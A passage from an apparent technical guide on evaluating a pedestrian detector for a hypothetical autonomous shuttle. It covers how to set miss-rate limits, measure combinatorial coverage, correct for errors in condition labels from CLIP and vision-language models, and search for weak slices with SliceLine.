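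For pedestrians, the strict filter is the more dangerous choice. A person walking along the pavement is not on a collision course until they step off the kerb, and the shuttle may need to have seen them before then. The shuttle's engineers decide to score everyone within 30 metres ahead, whether on the road or beside it, a distance the shuttle covers in six seconds at 5 m/s.

### The trouble with dropping small pedestrians

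Many test sets already leave out some objects. According to *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (2023), the KITTI driving benchmark scores only objects above a certain height in the image, and another benchmark, nuScenes, sets a maximum distance for each class of object. An engineer who reuses a benchmark's scoring code also adopts its exclusions.

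Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who covered few pixels, for three reasons. Neither software nor people can reliably tell the age or clothing of someone who appears as a blur. Small pedestrians also tend to be far away, where the vehicle has more time to brake. And because size is so closely tied to errors, an automated search would keep returning "small pedestrians", which the developers already know is a problem.

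These are good reasons for a study of search methods, but the filter can remove people who are close to the vehicle. With a typical camera, which has a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person's height in the image is 1,000 times their visible height divided by their distance. An adult 1.7 metres tall at 40 metres is about 43 pixels high, and a child 1.1 metres tall at 25 metres is 44. An adult at 10 metres who shows only 40 centimetres of head and shoulders above a parked car is 40 pixels high. A filter that drops everyone below 50 pixels removes all three, although the adult behind the car is two seconds away from the shuttle.

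Distance is therefore a better basis for exclusion than size in the image. The engineers can measure it with a laser scanner on the recording vehicle, even if the shuttle will rely on the camera. They should also publish the miss rate for small, nearby pedestrians separately from the search results. If the search keeps returning to small pedestrians, the engineers can run it again without them, but the first result is still a finding about safety.

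### From a risk target to a limit

The limit on the miss rate should follow from how often the whole vehicle may cause harm. In this invented example, the shuttle's operator will accept one collision caused by a missed pedestrian in a million hours of driving. The shuttle has to brake for someone in its path about once every ten hours, or 100,000 times in a million hours. When the camera misses the person, a separate short-range radar stops the shuttle in all but one case in 1,000. The camera may therefore miss the person in 1,000 of the 100,000 encounters, a miss rate of 1%.

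The allowance depends on the radar working equally well in every condition. If the radar failed in 1% of encounters in the rain, the camera could be allowed to fail in only 0.1% of them. A developer who relies on a second sensor should therefore test it in the conditions where the first is weak.

The 1% limit applies to encounters, whereas the test set measures misses in single images. The shuttle has several chances to detect each person during an encounter. If misses were independent, a detector that missed 25% of pedestrians in single images would miss the same person in five images in a row with probability 0.25⁵, or about 0.1%. Even this very poor detector would then have a miss rate ten times lower than the limit.

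Real misses often persist, because whatever hides the person in one image, such as a dark coat, is usually still there in the next, a tenth of a second later. In one recording that Kaul and colleagues examined, no detection matched a real vehicle in the lane ahead for about 16 seconds, or some 160 labelled frames.

Persistent misses make a detector much more likely to fail throughout an encounter. Suppose the detector never sees 10% of pedestrians and misses the other 90% at random in one image out of six. Its single-image miss rate is still 10% + 90% × 1/6 = 25%. But it misses everyone in the first group in all five images of an encounter, and almost nobody in the second, so it fails in about 10% of encounters instead of 0.1%. The single-image miss rate doesn't show this hundredfold difference.

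The engineers therefore need video as well as separate images. Suppose their recordings show that one in ten of the shuttle's misses belongs to a run that lasts until it is too late to brake. A miss rate of 10% in single images then leads to failure in about 1% of encounters, the most the risk target allows, so they set the limit for the single-image miss rate at 10%.

The figure of one in ten is the weak point because it is an average over all conditions. In a condition with a systematic cause, such as dark clothing on wet asphalt, a much larger share of the misses probably persists. If half of them did, a 10% miss rate would mean failure in 5% of encounters, five times the allowance. The team should measure persistence separately in any condition where the miss rate is close to the limit. If it has no video, the safe assumption is that every miss persists, which lowers the limit to 1%.

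#### One limit for every condition

A risk target for the whole service doesn't require the same limit in every operating condition. If rain at night accounts for 2% of encounters, the camera could fail in 30% of those and 0.4% of the rest, and the overall failure rate would still be just under 1%. The shuttle would meet its target, but a person crossing in front of it on a rainy night would depend on the radar almost one time in three.

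Such trade-offs are open to a practical objection as well as a moral one, because they rely on an estimate of how often each condition occurs. That estimate may be wrong, or the frequencies may change when the shuttle moves to another town. Koopman and Fratrik (2019) add in *How Many Operational Design Domains, Objects, and Events* that "unlikely" situations happen frequently to some vehicle in a large fleet. Setting the same limit for every condition avoids these problems, though it may be too strict for conditions in which a collision would do little harm.

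Research on slice discovery usually defines a weak slice relative to the model's average. Gannamaneni and colleagues, for example, looked for slices with at least 1.5 times the average error. For one railway model, the average error was so high that they had to lower the cut-off to the average itself. A relative cut-off is useful for finding a model's weakest conditions, but it finds none in a uniformly bad model, so the shuttle's safety case needs the fixed limit.

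### Measuring coverage

Once engineers have set the limit, they must check whether the test data contain the conditions it applies to. Koopman and Fratrik list four groups of factors that testers should combine: the operating conditions, the objects and events around the vehicle, its manoeuvres, and faults such as a dirty sensor. They argue that developers must either exclude a combination from the intended use or ensure the system handles it. They leave open how developers could do this for every combination, because there are so many.

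Combinatorial testing, a technique from software engineering, reduces the number of tests needed by covering small groups of factors instead of complete combinations. In pairwise testing, every pair of attributes from different dimensions has to appear in at least one test, and a single test can cover many pairs. Coverage is the share of all possible pairs that appear in the test set, and testers can calculate the same figure for groups of three or more attributes.

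*Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues, 2020) applied the technique to a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car. It described the scene with ten dimensions, including time of day, fog, road surface and the child's contrast with the background. After impossible cases were excluded, such as a wet road without reflections, 9,216 complete combinations remained. Software found 21 tests that covered all 321 pairs of attributes. Covering every group of three attributes took 73 tests.

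They also compared this planned set with random collection. On average, 21 random tests left between 28 and 29 pairs uncovered, and 50 random tests still left about three. Even 100 tests sometimes missed one or two. Ordinary driving would probably miss more pairs, because it doesn't sample every attribute equally often.

The same software can measure the gaps in an existing test set. Gladisch and colleagues had eight existing scenes, which covered 54.5% of the pairs, and the software specified 15 more to cover the rest. They then examined Cityscapes, a public collection of street images, treating the presence or absence of each kind of object as a dimension. The training images covered 89.8% of pairs. The validation images covered 82.9%, partly because none of them contained a tunnel. These figures describe only which objects appear together, not rain or lighting.

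For the shuttle, ten pedestrians are enough to cover all 78 pairs of attributes:

| | Lighting | Rain | Road type | Occlusion | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | None | Street | None | Dark |
| 2 | Day | Light | Junction | Heavy | Bright |
| 3 | Day | Moderate | Shared space | Partial | Bright |
| 4 | Dusk | None | Junction | Partial | Bright |
| 5 | Dusk | Light | Shared space | None | Dark |
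| 6 | Dusk | Moderate | Street | Heavy | Dark |
| 7 | Lit night | None | Shared space | Heavy | Bright |
| 8 | Lit night | Light | Street | Partial | Dark |
| 9 | Lit night | Moderate | Junction | None | Dark |
| 10 | Dusk | Light | Street | None | Bright |

A test set with these ten pedestrians has 100% pairwise coverage, but it is far too small to give a trustworthy miss rate. Pairwise testing works for conventional software because a fault usually appears every time the program receives the inputs that trigger it. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two to four factors at a time could find more than 90% of software failures. But a detector may find one person in the rain and miss the next, so a single success in a condition is very weak evidence that the detector works in that condition.

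Each pair needs examples from many different combinations of the other dimensions. Adding more images of the same ten combinations would solve only part of the problem, because all the pedestrians in moderate rain at night would still be unobstructed people in dark clothes at junctions. If the detector missed many of them, the engineers couldn't tell whether the rain or the clothing was responsible. If it missed none, it might still fail when a van hid a pedestrian's legs.

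*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) notes that an earlier version of the SOTIF standard suggests combinatorial testing. It also warns that coverage is difficult to argue from a sample of tests because neural networks are brittle. Pairwise coverage is best used as a minimum. Any gap proves that the test set is incomplete, and the team can use the list of gaps to decide where to drive next.

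### How many samples

The number of samples needed depends on the limit set for the miss rate. If the true miss rate in a condition is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, so a test with no misses in n samples puts a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the miss rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, the chance of seeing no misses would be less than 5%.

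To show that a miss rate is below 1%, the team needs about 300 samples with no misses. One miss raises the requirement to about 470. Covering all 162 full combinations of the shuttle's attributes at 300 samples each takes 48,600 samples, assuming the team can find exactly 300 of each. If a combination describes only one pedestrian in 2,000, the team would have to record 600,000 pedestrians in ordinary driving to get 300 samples of it.

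With a limit of 10%, 30 samples without a miss are enough for each combination, or 4,860 for all 162. But a detector that misses 5% of pedestrians has only a 21% chance of detecting all 30, so most of its acceptable conditions would fail the test. With 200 samples per combination, or 32,400 in total, the team could allow up to 12 misses in each and still conclude that the rate is below 10%. A condition with a true miss rate of 5% would then pass about four times in five.

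All of these numbers assume independent samples. Three hundred consecutive video frames of one man in a dark coat contain little more information than the first frame, for the same reason that a model that misses him in one frame tends to miss him in the next. The team should count separate encounters, preferably with different people on different days, and use the remaining frames to measure how long misses last.

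In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) consider it infeasible to test a model on every situation it could encounter and conclude that teams must concentrate on critical inputs. A test set with more examples of difficult conditions gives better evidence about those conditions, but its overall miss rate no longer reflects ordinary driving. To estimate the miss rate in ordinary driving, engineers have to weight each condition's miss rate by how often that condition occurs on the route.

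### Recorded, simulated and generated images

Recorded images are the best evidence of how the detector will perform because they come from real cameras in real weather. However, they are slow to collect, and some situations, such as a child running in front of a shuttle at dusk, are too dangerous to stage. Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose filling such gaps in the test data with synthetic data generated from written requirements.

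A simulator lets engineers place the same pedestrian in the same street under every combination of light and rain. Because the simulator generates the scene, the person's exact position and the conditions are already recorded, and nobody has to label the images. However, simulated rain, skin and cloth may not closely resemble those in the photographs used to train a network. *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (Attaoui, Pastore and Briand, 2024) uses a generative network to make the simulator's images more realistic.

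Generative models can also produce images from written descriptions. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) introduces PromptAttack, which uses this ability to test combinations that recordings lack. An expert defines the dimensions, and software selects combinations and inserts each one into a sentence, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". An image generator produces several pictures from each sentence, and the classifier under test labels them. PromptAttack then ranks the combinations, starting with those where the classifier has the least confidence in the right answer. It uses the median confidence across each combination's pictures so that a few badly generated ones don't decide the ranking.

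In an experiment with minivans, Metzen and colleagues tested 1,230 of the 18,720 possible combinations of attributes across five dimensions, using 16 images for each. They chose the combinations so that every group of three attributes appeared at least once. One classifier recognised the minivans when only one attribute changed, but it labelled 300 out of 1,000 as snowploughs when they were small, orange, seen from the rear and in a snowy forest. Testing only pairs of attributes could easily have missed this weakness, since the researchers needed at least three dimensions to explain most of the variation in such errors.

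Generated images introduce errors into the test. If the generator draws a snowplough when asked for a minivan, a correct classifier appears to be wrong. In a separate test with cars, an automated check found that about 89% of images matched the requested colour, background and type. Two later versions of the image generator were much worse at revealing weaknesses that the researchers had planted, apparently because they followed the descriptions less faithfully. For a pedestrian detector, someone still has to draw the bounding boxes, because the description doesn't specify where the person stands.

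The greatest doubt is whether results on synthetic images apply to real ones. Metzen and colleagues collected 16 real photographs that matched the description of the orange minivan. The classifier ConvNeXt-B had mistaken only 1% of the generated minivans for snowploughs, but it made the same mistake on 6 of the 16 photographs. VGG16, an older classifier, made it on 25% of the generated images and 8 of the 16 photographs. The weakness therefore occurs on real images too, but the test on generated images had greatly understated it for ConvNeXt-B.

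Sixteen photographs are very few, and they may have differed from the generated images in other ways, but chance alone can't plausibly explain a difference between 1% and 38%. If a detector fails on synthetic images, the engineers have good reason to look for real examples, but success on them is only weak evidence that the detector is safe. The engineers should therefore report synthetic results separately and never count them toward the required number of recorded samples. They can check how well synthetic results transfer to real images by comparing the two in conditions where they have plenty of both.

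### The shuttle's test

The shuttle's engineers collect 20,000 recorded samples. They count a pedestrian as missed if no box reaches an IoU of 0.5 at the cut-off used on the road, and they include every pedestrian up to 30 metres ahead, regardless of size. The detector misses 1,000 of the 20,000, or 5%. The limit is 10% in any condition.

The overall rate is half the limit, but individual conditions may still be above it. If the samples were spread evenly, each of the 162 full combinations would have about 123 samples, fewer than the 200 needed for a reasonable chance of showing that an average condition is below the limit. A pair such as "lit night and moderate rain" would have more than 2,000. The real samples are spread very unevenly, so the engineers can expect good evidence for single attributes and most pairs, but very little for the rarest full combinations.

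## Labelling images with their conditions and correcting label errors

The engineers of the hypothetical shuttle know which of their 20,000 pedestrians the detector missed, but they can't work out the miss rate in rain until every pedestrian has a rain label. Labelling every pedestrian on five dimensions takes 100,000 labels. Instruments and maps can supply some of these with almost no extra work, while others require a person or a model to examine the image. All of these sources produce some errors. Random errors make the miss rate in a difficult condition look lower than it is, because they mix pedestrians from easier conditions into that group.

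### Logs, maps and weather records

A recording vehicle usually logs the time, its position and its heading. These are enough to calculate the sun's position and, with a map, to find the type of road. *Zenseact Open Dataset* (Alibeigi, Ljungbergh and colleagues, 2023) provides the time, position, weather, road type and solar elevation for each of 100,000 road images from 14 European countries.

A condition label can be no more precise than the record it comes from. The driving dataset *DrivIng* (2026) consists of three continuous recordings, one each for day, dusk and night. The dusk recording lasts about 34 minutes, long enough for the light to change a great deal, so pedestrians at its start and end share a label despite appearing in very different light. *RoadSens-4M* (2025), a dataset of road measurements, has a weather file organised by day, which isn't detailed enough to show whether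 someone crossed before a shower or during it.

Rain changes too quickly for most weather records to capture. *Windshield wipers on connected vehicles produce high-accuracy rainfall maps* (Bartos, Park and colleagues, 2019) compared wiper use, weather radar and the nearest rain gauges with dashboard video from three storms. When the video showed rain, the wipers were on 93.1% of the time, radar detected rain 89.5% of the time, and the gauges detected it only 44.5% of the time. All three correctly indicated no rain at least 96% of the time when the video showed none. Gauges are often far from the vehicle, and both gauges and radar gave only five-minute averages.

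Wiper speed, however, was a poor guide to how hard it was raining. A wiper log can therefore separate rain from no rain, but not the shuttle's "light" band from its "moderate" one. Bartos and colleagues note that many newer vehicles have optical sensors that measure the rate of rainfall directly. A team that is still planning its recordings should fit one of these sensors.

### Human annotators

In the Zenseact dataset, human annotators drew the bounding boxes, marked whether the road was wet or snowy, and recorded properties such as the degree of occlusion. Logs don't contain occlusion information, such as how much of a pedestrian a parked van hides. The annotations then went through a second round of quality checks.

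Annotators also disagree, especially about attributes without a fixed boundary. For example, people often differ on whether the label "pale skin" applies to a photograph in CelebA, a public collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. A written guide with example images reduces such disagreement. Having two people label the same few hundred pedestrians measures how much remains.

Whether a team can label its images by hand depends on the size of the test set. At ten seconds each, labelling the clothing of 20,000 pedestrians takes about 56 hours, which is feasible for the shuttle's engineers. A carmaker with millions of images would need a model to label most of them.

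### Zero-shot labelling with CLIP

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images to text. OpenAI trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a second network does the same for a sentence. Training pushed the embeddings of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Engineers can use the result for zero-shot labelling, which means labelling without giving the model any examples of the task. To label a pedestrian's clothing, they would proceed as follows:

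1. They cut the pedestrian out of the image, using the annotated box, and extend the crop to a square, the format CLIP expects.
2. They write a sentence for each attribute, such as "a photo of a person in dark clothes" and "a photo of a person in bright clothes".
3. CLIP turns the crop and both sentences into embeddings.
4. Software computes the cosine similarity between the crop and each sentence. This is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
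5. The softmax function turns the similarities into shares that add up to 1, and the pedestrian gets the attribute with the largest share.

The similarities are often close. Suppose they are 0.27 for dark clothes and 0.25 for bright ones. CLIP multiplies both by about 100 before applying the softmax, so the difference becomes 2 and the shares are 88% and 12%. The engineers shouldn't treat the 88% as the probability that the label is right, because nobody has checked it against real labels.

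Wording affects the labels, so engineers often write several sentences for each attribute, for instance with "man", "woman" and "person", and combine the results. Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues tested this in *Investigating CLIP Performance for Meta-data Generation in AD Datasets* (2023). On CelebA, using several sentences instead of one raised accuracy for age from 78% to 86% but lowered it for pale skin from 84% to 56%, possibly because the extra sentences used words such as "sickly" that widened the category.

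Accuracy can make a labeller look better than it is when the attribute is rare. CLIP labelled hats correctly in 96% of the CelebA photographs, but only 56% of the people it labelled as wearing a hat were wearing one. Fewer than 5% of the people in the dataset wear hats, so mislabelling a small share of the others was enough to make them almost half of the "hat" group.

Pedestrians are harder for CLIP to label than celebrity portraits. On images from a driving simulator, CLIP identified the colour of the shirt 45% of the time and that of the trousers 17%. It tended to give both garments the same colour, apparently the dominant one in the crop. On 60 pedestrians from Cityscapes, its accuracy was 78% for shirts and 48% for trousers. Two people judged whether those labels were plausible, a test that Gannamaneni, Sadaghiani and colleagues acknowledge was lenient. People who check labels should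 record their own answer before seeing the model's.

The shuttle's two clothing attributes, bright and dark, suit CLIP better, but CLIP uses only the pixels, so it will probably label many white coats "dark" at night.

### Newer vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. Dataset builders already use such models to label conditions. For *EventDrive* (2026), one model described each front-view image, and a second turned the description into questions and answers about weather, visibility, road condition and three other topics. An engineer who reuses such labels also inherits the models' mistakes.

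These models do fairly well on broad questions. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (Chouai, Okumus and Kugele, 2026) reports a score of about 89% on weather and lighting for a fairly small model. Finer categories are harder. For *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026), Ünal, Dierend and colleagues collected ten images for each of 232 concepts, including road markings, signs and 12 kinds of weather. Most of the concepts come from the ISO taxonomy or are close to it. The researchers gave the models no training examples and counted how often each model named the concept that an image was chosen to show.

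Instructions greatly affected how many concepts GPT-4o found. Given a plain list of all 232 concepts, it found 40%. Splitting the task among five "experts", such as one for weather and one for signs, raised this to 59%, and asking each to reason through defined criteria raised it to 73%. Asking the model to re-examine its answers lowered the result to 36%. The researchers then gave the best instructions to four models and also tested the models on Mapillary Vistas, a street-image dataset with fewer and broader categories, where they could measure precision as well.

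| Model | Recall, all 232 concepts | Recall, weather | Precision on Mapillary Vistas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Molmo-72B | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The weather column is based on 120 images, so the gap between 0.72 and 0.77 is only six images and could easily be due to chance. The images are also easier than those in a test set would be, since the researchers picked them to show each concept clearly, and most were taken in daylight. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

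Ünal and colleagues judge a recall of 0.73 too low for a vehicle to rely on while driving, but good enough for offline work that people check. Their main experiment doesn't report precision, which an auditor needs to correct a miss rate for label errors. They couldn't count false labels because each image had only one correct answer, even if it showed several conditions.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers settle on these sources:

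| Dimension | Source of the label | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | Clock, position and light sensor | A bridge shades the sensor, so day becomes "dusk" |
| Rain | Vision-language model | The model overlooks rain in dark images |
| Road type | Position and map | A position error near a junction |
| Occlusion | Human annotators | Disagreement near the 10% and 50% boundaries |
| Clothing | CLIP | A bright coat at night becomes "dark" |

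### Measuring label quality

Label precision is the share of samples given an attribute label that truly have the attribute. Label recall is the share of samples with the attribute that get the label. In their 2025 paper, Gannamaneni and colleagues measured both by checking 60 samples per attribute by hand. They used a larger version of CLIP on pedestrians from BDD100k (driving images), Cityscapes, and RailSem19 (views from trains and trams). The table lists precision first and recall second.

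| Label | BDD100k | Cityscapes | RailSem19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.69 / 0.93 | 0.56 / 0.97 | 0.42 / 0.94 |
| Adult | 0.95 / 0.76 | 0.99 / 0.70 | 0.97 / 0.55 |
| Bright clothing | 0.81 / 0.30 | 0.85 / 0.23 | 0.79 / 0.66 |
| Dark clothing | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.89 |
| Dark skin | 0.82 / 0.92 | 0.55 / 0.71 | 0.56 / 0.76 |
| White skin | 0.99 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.91 | 0.89 / 0.75 |

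On RailSem19, more than half of the people labelled "young" were adults, so a miss rate for that group would mostly describe adults. On Cityscapes, CLIP correctly labelled only 23% of the people in bright clothes and put the rest in the "dark" group, where they made up about a third. If the tested model misses people in dark clothes more often, including those brightly dressed people would make the measured miss rate for the "dark" group too low.

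To estimate a label's precision, the checker draws 60 random samples with the label and counts how many are correct. The standard error is about 6 percentage points when precision is near 0.70 and about 3 points when it is near 0.95. To estimate recall, the checker also draws from the samples without the label to estimate how many the labeller missed, then scales both results up to the size of their groups.

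These figures exclude small pedestrians. The shuttle's engineers kept small pedestrians, so they should expect worse labels for people who cover few pixels and check some of those labels separately.

### Correcting the miss rate

Once the engineers know the label precisions, they can undo some of the damage. Let q1 be the precision of the label "has the attribute" and q0 the precision of "lacks it". Let e1 and e0 be the miss rates observed in the two labelled groups, and t1 and t0 the true miss rates with and without the attribute. Each labelled group is a mixture of pedestrians who have the attribute and pedestrians who don't:

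e1 = q1·t1 + (1 − q1)·t0

e0 = (1 − q0)·t1 + q0·t0

To remove t0, multiply the first equation by q0 and the second by (1 − q1), then subtract. What remains on the right is t1 multiplied by q0·q1 − (1 − q1)(1 − q0), which simplifies to q1 + q0 − 1. Therefore:

t1 = [q0·e1 − (1 − q1)·e0] / (q1 + q0 − 1)

Gannamaneni and colleagues use this formula in their search for weak slices. It closely resembles one that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common something is from an imperfect test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the older formula for cases where one language model grades another's answers.

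On the shuttle, the vision-language model labels 2,000 pedestrians "moderate rain", and the detector misses 14% of them. It misses 4% of the other 18,000. The engineers check 60 pedestrians from each group against the video, the wiper log and the radar record, and estimate q1 = 0.70 and q0 = 0.95. The corrected miss rate is (0.95 × 0.14 − 0.30 × 0.04) / 0.65, or 18.6%. The same calculation for pedestrians outside moderate rain gives 3.2%. The corrected rates account for all 1,000 misses:

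| Label | True condition | Pedestrians | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rain | Moderate rain | 1,400 | 261 |
| Moderate rain | Other | 600 | 19 |
| Other | Moderate rain | 900 | 168 |
| Other | Other | 17,100 | 552 |

The labeller found 1,400 of the 2,300 pedestrians who were actually in moderate rain, a recall of 61%. The observed rate of 14% already exceeded the shuttle's 10% limit, but a condition with an observed rate of 8% could have a true rate above the limit and go unnoticed.

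With 60 checks, two standard errors on q1 are about 0.12. If q1 were 0.82, the corrected miss rate would be about 16%, and if it were 0.58, about 22%. Checking 240 pedestrians labelled "moderate rain" instead of 60 would narrow this range to between 17% and 20%. The same uncertainty in q0 changes the corrected rate by less than one percentage point, so extra checks reduce the uncertainty more in the rain group. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a method for dividing hand-labelled samples to shorten the confidence interval in the related grading problem.

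The recall estimate is much less certain because the "other" group is so large. The labeller would have missed 180 rainy pedestrians at q0 = 0.99, for a recall of 89%, but 1,800 at q0 = 0.90, for a recall of 44%.

Label precision also depends on the test set. If moderate rain were ten times rarer and the labeller made mistakes at the same rates, its precision would fall from 70% to about 17%, because most of the rain labels would then be on pedestrians who were not in moderate rain. The engineers therefore need new precision figures when they change the test images, but not when they only retrain the detector.

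### Labels that carry too little information

The formula becomes unreliable when q1 + q0 is close to 1. Suppose 10% of pedestrians are in moderate rain and the labeller assigns labels at random. Then 10% of the "rain" labels and 90% of the "other" labels are right, so the denominator is zero. The two labelled groups have the same mixture of conditions, so no calculation can separate the conditions.

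When the denominator is just above zero, the formula's answer is mostly noise. With q1 = 0.15 and q0 = 0.90, the denominator is 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the observed miss rate e1 moves the corrected rate by 18 points. For the shuttle's rain labels, the same change moves it by about 1.5 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes the same instability in the Rogan–Gladen formula.

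The Fraunhofer method therefore discards a slice when the denominator is close to zero. On CelebA this removed "wearing a hat and pale skin", which had ranked as the worst slice before correction. An auditor who discards a slice in this way should report it as untested, because the labels can't be used to determine how well the model performs in that condition.

### When labeller and detector fail together

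The derivation used a single miss rate, t1, for everyone in moderate rain, whether or not the labeller had noticed the rain. This is reasonable if the labeller's errors are independent of the detector's. But both work from the same image, and a dark, blurred image may cause both to fail. Gannamaneni and colleagues found that the errors were not always independent. Their full equation has extra terms to account for this, but measuring them takes so much human work, especially for combinations of attributes, that they left these terms out of the search.

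This can make a large difference, as the shuttle's figures show. Each row below uses the same label precisions and exactly reproduces the observed miss rates of 14% and 4%.

| Miss rate outside moderate rain | In rain, labelled correctly | In rain, overlooked by the labeller | True miss rate in moderate rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0% | 18.3% | 4.0% | 12.7% |
| 3.2% | 18.6% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 2.0% | 19.1% | 42.0% | 28.1% |

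The middle row shows the result under the independence assumption. In the last row, the labeller overlooks rain mainly in images where the detector also does badly, and the formula understates the miss rate by almost ten points. In the first row, the labeller overlooks only rain that hardly affects the detector, and the formula overstates the miss rate. All three rates exceed the 10% limit, so the size of the problem is more uncertain than its existence. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024), on disparities between racial groups, similarly recommends showing decision makers how the estimates change with the assumed level of error in the group labels.

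Shared cues can distort the result in other ways. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) examines lending data in which analysts guess an applicant's race from where they live. Location is also related to income, and so to loan approval, so the guessed labels tend to exaggerate the gap between groups. A rain labeller that labelled every blurred image as rainy would have a similar effect, because the rain group would then include dry, blurred images in which the detector also misses people.

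One remedy is to take the label from a source other than the image, such as weather radar. Radar makes many errors, but a dark coat or a blurred lens doesn't cause them. A less accurate label can therefore give a more accurate corrected miss rate. This fits the finding in *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) that a classifier's accuracy in assigning people to groups poorly predicts how well it helps measure a gap between them.

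Another remedy is for annotators to establish the true rain condition of every pedestrian the detector missed, which is feasible because there are only 1,000. Dividing the number of misses in moderate rain by the total number of pedestrians in moderate rain gives the miss rate without any assumption about shared failures. The engineers still have to estimate that total from random checks. Sixty checks of the "other" group are too few, since two standard errors correspond to about 1,000 pedestrians, but 600 checks reduce that to about 320. If the annotators found 428 misses in moderate rain, the miss rate with 600 checks would be between 16% and 22%, before allowing for errors in q1.

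### How well the correction works

CelebA comes with human labels for every attribute, so Gannamaneni and colleagues could compare corrected error rates with the true ones. The model under test had to recognise that each photograph showed a person, and it often failed when the person wore a hat. For women in hats, the error rate was 38% using CLIP's labels, 61% after correction and 69% using the human labels. For people in hats without beards, the corresponding rates were 33%, 69% and 51%, so the uncorrected rate was 18 percentage points too low and the corrected rate 18 points too high.

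Across the seven slices the method ranked worst, the uncorrected rates were off by 16 percentage points on average and the corrected ones by 10. The uncorrected rates were always too low, while the corrected ones were too high for six of the seven slices. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is the safer mistake. That is true when an engineer is deciding what to investigate, but a safety case needs an accurate rate, and an overestimate could lead the team to collect more images for a condition that doesn't need them.

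The correction can be extended to combinations of attributes, but it becomes even less reliable. To avoid checking every combination by hand, the researchers multiply the precisions for the separate dimensions. The denominators multiply too, so if each of the shuttle's five dimensions had a denominator of 0.65, a pair would have 0.42 and all five together 0.12. Multiplying also assumes that mistakes in different dimensions are unrelated, which is doubtful for rain and clothing because darkness affects both labels. For an important pair, such as dark clothing in moderate rain, the engineers should draw another 60 samples and check both labels together.

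## Searching for combinations of conditions where the model fails

The engineers of the hypothetical shuttle now have a table with 20,000 rows, one for each pedestrian. Each row records five attributes and whether the detector missed the person. The engineers can read the 14 miss rates for single attribute values by eye, but the five dimensions define 767 slices, and the worst may be a combination that nobody thought to check.

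Researchers first automated this search on ordinary data tables, such as census records, whose columns already describe each row. In *SliceLine*, Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021) present an algorithm guaranteed to find the highest-scoring slices in such a table. They point out that an earlier tool, Slice Finder, leaves out any slice that lies inside a broader slice it has already reported. On the shuttle's data, Slice Finder could report moderate rain but omit moderate rain at night, where the detector does much worse.

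### How SliceLine works

SliceLine starts with the broadest slices and works towards narrower ones:

1. It counts the pedestrians and the misses for each single attribute. It discards any attribute with fewer samples than a minimum size, by default 1% of the data and never less than 32. For the shuttle the minimum is 200.
2. It gives each remaining slice a score and keeps the best ones in a ranked list, whose length the user chooses.
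3. It combines the surviving attributes into pairs, always from different dimensions. It then counts, discards and scores the pairs in the same way and updates the list.
4. It joins pairs that share an attribute into triples, and continues with larger combinations until no candidates remain or it reaches a maximum number of attributes.

The score weighs how badly the model does on a slice against how small the slice is:

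score = a × (slice error − overall error) / overall error − (1 − a) × (all samples − slice size) / slice size

The weight a lies between 0 and 1. Gannamaneni and colleagues set it to 0.95 in the Fraunhofer audit method, as Sagadeeva and Boehm did in most of their experiments. The whole test set always scores 0, and SliceLine lists only slices that score above 0.

The table gives worked examples for three of the shuttle's slices, using the observed miss rates. "Rain at night" means moderate rain on a lit street after dark.

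| Slice | Samples | Missed | Error term | Size term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate rain | 2,000 | 280 (14%) | 1.71 | 0.45 | 1.26 |
| Rain at night | 400 | 100 (25%) | 3.80 | 2.45 | 1.35 |
| Rain at night, dark clothing | 150 | 51 (34%) | 5.51 | 6.62 | −1.11 |

For moderate rain, the error term is 0.95 × (0.14 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 1.71, and the size term is 0.05 × (20,000 − 2,000) / 2,000 = 0.45. Rain at night ranks slightly higher because its higher miss rate outweighs its smaller size. The order depends heavily on the weight a. At a = 0.90, moderate rain would score 0.72 and rain at night −1.30, so rain at night would drop off the list.

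SliceLine saves time by pruning, or skipping combinations that can't make the list. A slice can't contain more pedestrians or more misses than a broader slice that contains it. If the test set has only 180 heavily occluded pedestrians in shared spaces, SliceLine doesn't need to count how many of them wore dark clothes.

SliceLine also prunes by score. Rain at night contains 100 misses, so the worst possible slice inside it that still meets the minimum size would have 200 pedestrians, all 100 misses, and a score of 3.60. If the list is already full of slices with higher scores, SliceLine can skip every slice inside rain at night without losing a result.

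Sagadeeva and Boehm needed pruning because they searched very large tables. One had 192 million rows and about 76 million attributes, only 209 of which met the minimum size. Searching it took less than 45 minutes on a cluster of computers. The shuttle's 767 slices are few enough for software to count them all.

### Rare conditions with high miss rates

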